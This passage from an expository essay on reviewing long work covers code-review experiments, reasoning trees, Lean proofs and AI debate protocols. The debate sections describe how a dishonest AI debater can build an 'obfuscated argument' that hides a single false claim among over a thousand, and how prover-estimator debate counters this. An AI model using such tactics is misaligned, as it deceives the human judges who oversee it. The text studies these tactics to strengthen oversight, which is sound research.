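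The two groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well, and only the fall in false alarms was statistically significant. In screen recordings, reviewers with separate pull requests looked up the surrounding code more often before commenting, which may explain the fall. But the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for their number. Six independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

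The lack of a time saving is not very surprising, because the two changes were largely unrelated to begin with and splitting them removed hardly any dependencies. It only spared reviewers the work of sorting out which lines belonged together, which doesn't take long in 100 lines. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that switching between pull requests used up some of the time saved. Their experiment can't show whether splitting would help more with 1,000 lines, or with changes that depend on each other.

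### Reading order and checklists

Before their working-memory experiment, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2017) developed a theory of how to order the parts of a code change for reviewers in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*. They drew on interviews with 12 developers, a survey of 201 reviewers and records of 292 reviews at one company. In 53% of reviews there, the reviewer started with the first file the software showed, although the software listed files alphabetically.

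The theory's main principle is to keep related parts together, ideally on the same screen. Another is to provide information before the reviewer needs it. When the two conflict, grouping should take priority, because a reviewer can make an assumption and confirm it a moment later. Closely related parts should form chunks, which the software then groups in the same way. Reviewers should be able to understand the rule behind the order.

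These principles would usually keep the boundary small, because a reviewer who finishes one group of related parts can forget most of it before starting the next. They help with the separate chains of layout A but not with layout C, whose steps have only one possible order.

The evidence for the theory is mostly about what people prefer. In the survey, 102 of 123 respondents wanted related parts close together, and 82 of 119 preferred grouping to having information in advance. The team's later experiment with 50 developers was inconclusive about whether grouping helps reviewers find defects faster.

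The order of files also affects which ones reviewers attend to, even when the files don't depend on each other. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two mistakes in unconnected files and found that position mattered for only one, an unhandled special case. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first.

Review software could use this effect by showing the riskiest files first. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) used 9,475 past reviews of a large commercial program to calculate where the files that had received comments would have appeared in a different order. They scored each order by the position of the first such file, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Putting the files with the largest changes first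 scored 0.560 on average, compared with 0.538 for alphabetical order. The difference is very small, but the reviewers had originally seen the files alphabetically, which probably favoured that order.

Researchers have also tried telling reviewers what to look for. In one experiment, 70 professional developers reviewed the three code changes from Baum and colleagues' working-memory experiment. One group reviewed the changes however they liked, another used an 18-item checklist, and a third used a guided checklist that took them through the items for one part of the code at a time. Participants did badly with all three methods, finding on average 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones.

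The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, and the ordinary checklist seemed to help with one of the large changes, but neither helped consistently. Using the guided checklist also took about half an hour longer. Most of the participants had little experience of code review, and developers in the earlier experiment had found several times as many defects in the same changes without any checklist. Instructions to check each part apparently don't help much when the reviewer doesn't understand the code.

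### Premise lists and premise trees for AI reasoning

An AI system can make its work easier to check by listing the premises of each step. For example, step 7 of a calculation might be that a bill comes to €120 with tax, with step 3 (the goods cost €100) and step 5 (the tax rate is 20%) listed as its premises. The reviewer can confirm the multiplication without reading steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. Such lists also helped language models find errors in the experiments with explicit premises. But a premise may be missing from the list, as in Lamport's proof about the clock.

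Most AI reasoning doesn't list the premises of each step, so other software has to reconstruct them. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that does this and shows users the result as a tree. A language model divides the reasoning into sentences and identifies the premises of each sentence that makes a checkable claim. ReasonDiag then searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and translates logical claims into formulas so that a solver can test whether they follow from their premises. Clicking on a step shows the steps it relies on and the steps that rely on it, with suspected errors in red.

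A student with little knowledge of AI used the tree to investigate a wrong answer at the end of a 97-step calculation. She followed the red path back to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but didn't reduce that digit.

Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had tried the system on two examples. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Its display of how errors spread scored lower, at 5.44. These ratings show that people liked the system, but the study didn't measure how many errors they found or how long they took, and no comparison group read the same reasoning as plain text.

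ReasonDiag's automatic checks also raised many false alarms. In 13 annotated examples, they found 80% of the wrong steps on average, but only 31% of the steps they flagged were wrong. GPT-5, when simply told to look for errors, found 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of its flags were correct. About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from error propagation, in which the system wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it. A reviewer can dismiss such a group quickly by checking the step where it began.

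The tree is least useful when steps have the most dependencies. Several participants complained about the number of lines, and one said that with many crossing links "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". A display of layout C would have 276 lines for 24 steps.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A reviewer who trusts proof-checking software such as Lean can ignore almost all the dependencies in a proof and treat the whole proof as a module, with the theorem as its interface. The reviewer still has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it relies on, directly or indirectly. They also have to confirm that the proof uses no unproved assumptions beyond the accepted ones, but Lean can list the assumptions it uses.

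The definitions need particularly careful checking. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a file mistakenly defines a prime as any number that isn't divisible by 2 or 3. The conjecture then becomes easy to prove, because the numbers just below and just above any multiple of 6 qualify, even when they aren't prime, as with 119 (7 × 17) and 121 (11 × 11). Lean would accept the proof, since every step is valid. Even standard definitions can surprise a reader. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0.

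The group theory project in *FormaTheoria* (2026) has about 30,000 items of its own behind one major theorem, but a reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to check any of the proofs or read lemmas that occur only in proofs. The reader still has to compare the Lean version of the theorem with the original, and trace each term in the Lean version back through the definitions to terms they already trust. This takes longer if the statement uses many specialised terms, but a longer proof of the same statement doesn't add to the time.

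The method works only for claims that someone can state precisely enough for a computer to check. For a program, that means writing a specification, and Heiser's sorting example shows how easy it is to leave out something important. A business plan or a policy recommendation may have no formal statement to prove.

### Obfuscated arguments

Research on *debate* raises a more fundamental objection. In debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The AIs break a disputed claim into subclaims, choose one they disagree about and break that down too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a long pull request. One AI says that a function in it returns a wrong value, and the other defends each stage of the calculation. The dispute narrows to what a library function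 does, and then to which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

If each round of a debate splits a claim in two, ten rounds are enough to reach any one of 1,024 steps, and doubling the length of the argument adds only one round. Review time would then grow far more slowly than the work. However, this works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to challenge.

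Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but didn't know much physics. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what their words meant, so the researchers introduced rules against these tactics. Under one rule, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to a disputed statement answered questions about it, so that the debater couldn't reinterpret it later.

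But dishonest debaters could still produce an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows.

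A debater can do the same with other subjects. To defend a false conclusion F, they choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and exactly one is false, so each has a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who settled 100 claims chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

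Honest debaters also needed long arguments in which every step mattered. Two of their arguments had about 30 parts each, with less than half of the structure written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with them. A dishonest opponent can answer that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one without checking most of the steps. They believed that dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they didn't report how often these arguments won.

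Obfuscated arguments are compatible with local soundness. A reviewer who could settle every one of the 1,024 claims would find one that fails and reject the argument. Reviewers miss the flaw when they check only a sample of the steps, or when they can say only that each step is probably right. Obfuscated arguments are therefore evidence against checking long work in much less than linear time, but not against checking it part by part.

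Writing out the whole argument avoids the problem in theory. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a form of debate in which one AI writes down every step, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that one step. The time the person needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument, because the opposing AI searches for the error. This works only if people can judge each step and the opposing AI can recognise the wrong one.

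The drawback is that an argument people can follow may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000, writing everything out takes a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would take 2,000, but then the opposing AI has to choose which step to expand, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

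A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things such a case would need.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from hiding a mistake where nobody can find it.

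In the example with 1,024 claims, the estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and the prover can't show that any of these figures is wrong. But the argument fails if even one claim is false, so 99.9% for each is too low to support the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than its opponent.

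An honest prover can win too, but only with a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps whose errors are independent. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely, and few judges could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. An argument from five independent tests, each with a 70% chance of detecting a fault in a program, is more stable. The chance that all five miss the fault is 0.2%, and rises only to 1% if the true detection rate is 60%.

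The stability condition excludes a lot of honest work, because long chains of necessary steps are usually unstable when the judge is slightly unsure about each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol is meant to reject an argument when its soundness is unclear. They think it is reasonable to be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim alone, rather than its probability given the others.

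Barnes praised the paper but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims down recursively. This seems right for the original problem of telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, because the new protocol protects the judge from the dishonest ones by rejecting both. Irving adds that, besides being stable, the argument must be compact, and the prover must know how to answer its own subclaims correctly. Experiments are needed to find out how often useful arguments meet all these conditions.

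An author who wants to be believed should give several independent reasons for a conclusion where possible. If each reason is enough on its own, a mistake in one still leaves the conclusion supported by the others.

### The costs of modules

Dividing work into modules creates extra work. Someone has to write the interfaces, which an AI system can do quickly, and a reviewer has to check that they are complete and that the modules fit together. Suppose checking an interface takes 15 minutes and checking the fit between two modules takes 10 minutes. The next table adds these times to the model of a reviewer with notes, using modules of six steps. The figures for layout C hold only if the author removes every direct dependency between steps in different modules.

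| Arrangement | 24 steps | 48 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout B, undivided | 143 minutes | 287 minutes | × 2.0 |
| Layout B, in modules | 233 minutes | 477 minutes | × 2.0 |
| Layout C, undivided | 396 minutes | 1,368 minutes | × 3.5 |
| Layout C, in modules that each connect only to the next | 270 minutes | 550 minutes | × 2.0 |
| Layout C, in modules that all connect to each other | 300 minutes | 760 minutes | × 2.5 |

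Dividing the work into modules makes a single chain slower to review, because it was already easy to check one step at a time. Modules save time in layout C, and they save more as the work gets longer. But if every module connects to every other, checking that they fit together still makes review time grow faster than the work.

Splitting work too finely could also deprive reviewers of context. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, and recorded whether programmers later changed the same files to fix a bug. Later fixes were least common for files in pull requests of around ten files, and more common for those in very small or very large pull requests. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%.

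The result for small pull requests is weak evidence against splitting. More than half of the files later needed a bug fix, so the measure probably also reflects how often programmers work on a file. Small pull requests may include many quick repairs to files that already had problems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the smallest possible pieces are the safest.

Some judgements cannot be split into parts. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. For example, a doctor might recognise a rare disease from a combination of mild symptoms, none of which would convince a reviewer on its own. The reviewer could learn more from the doctor's record on earlier cases than from a list of premises.
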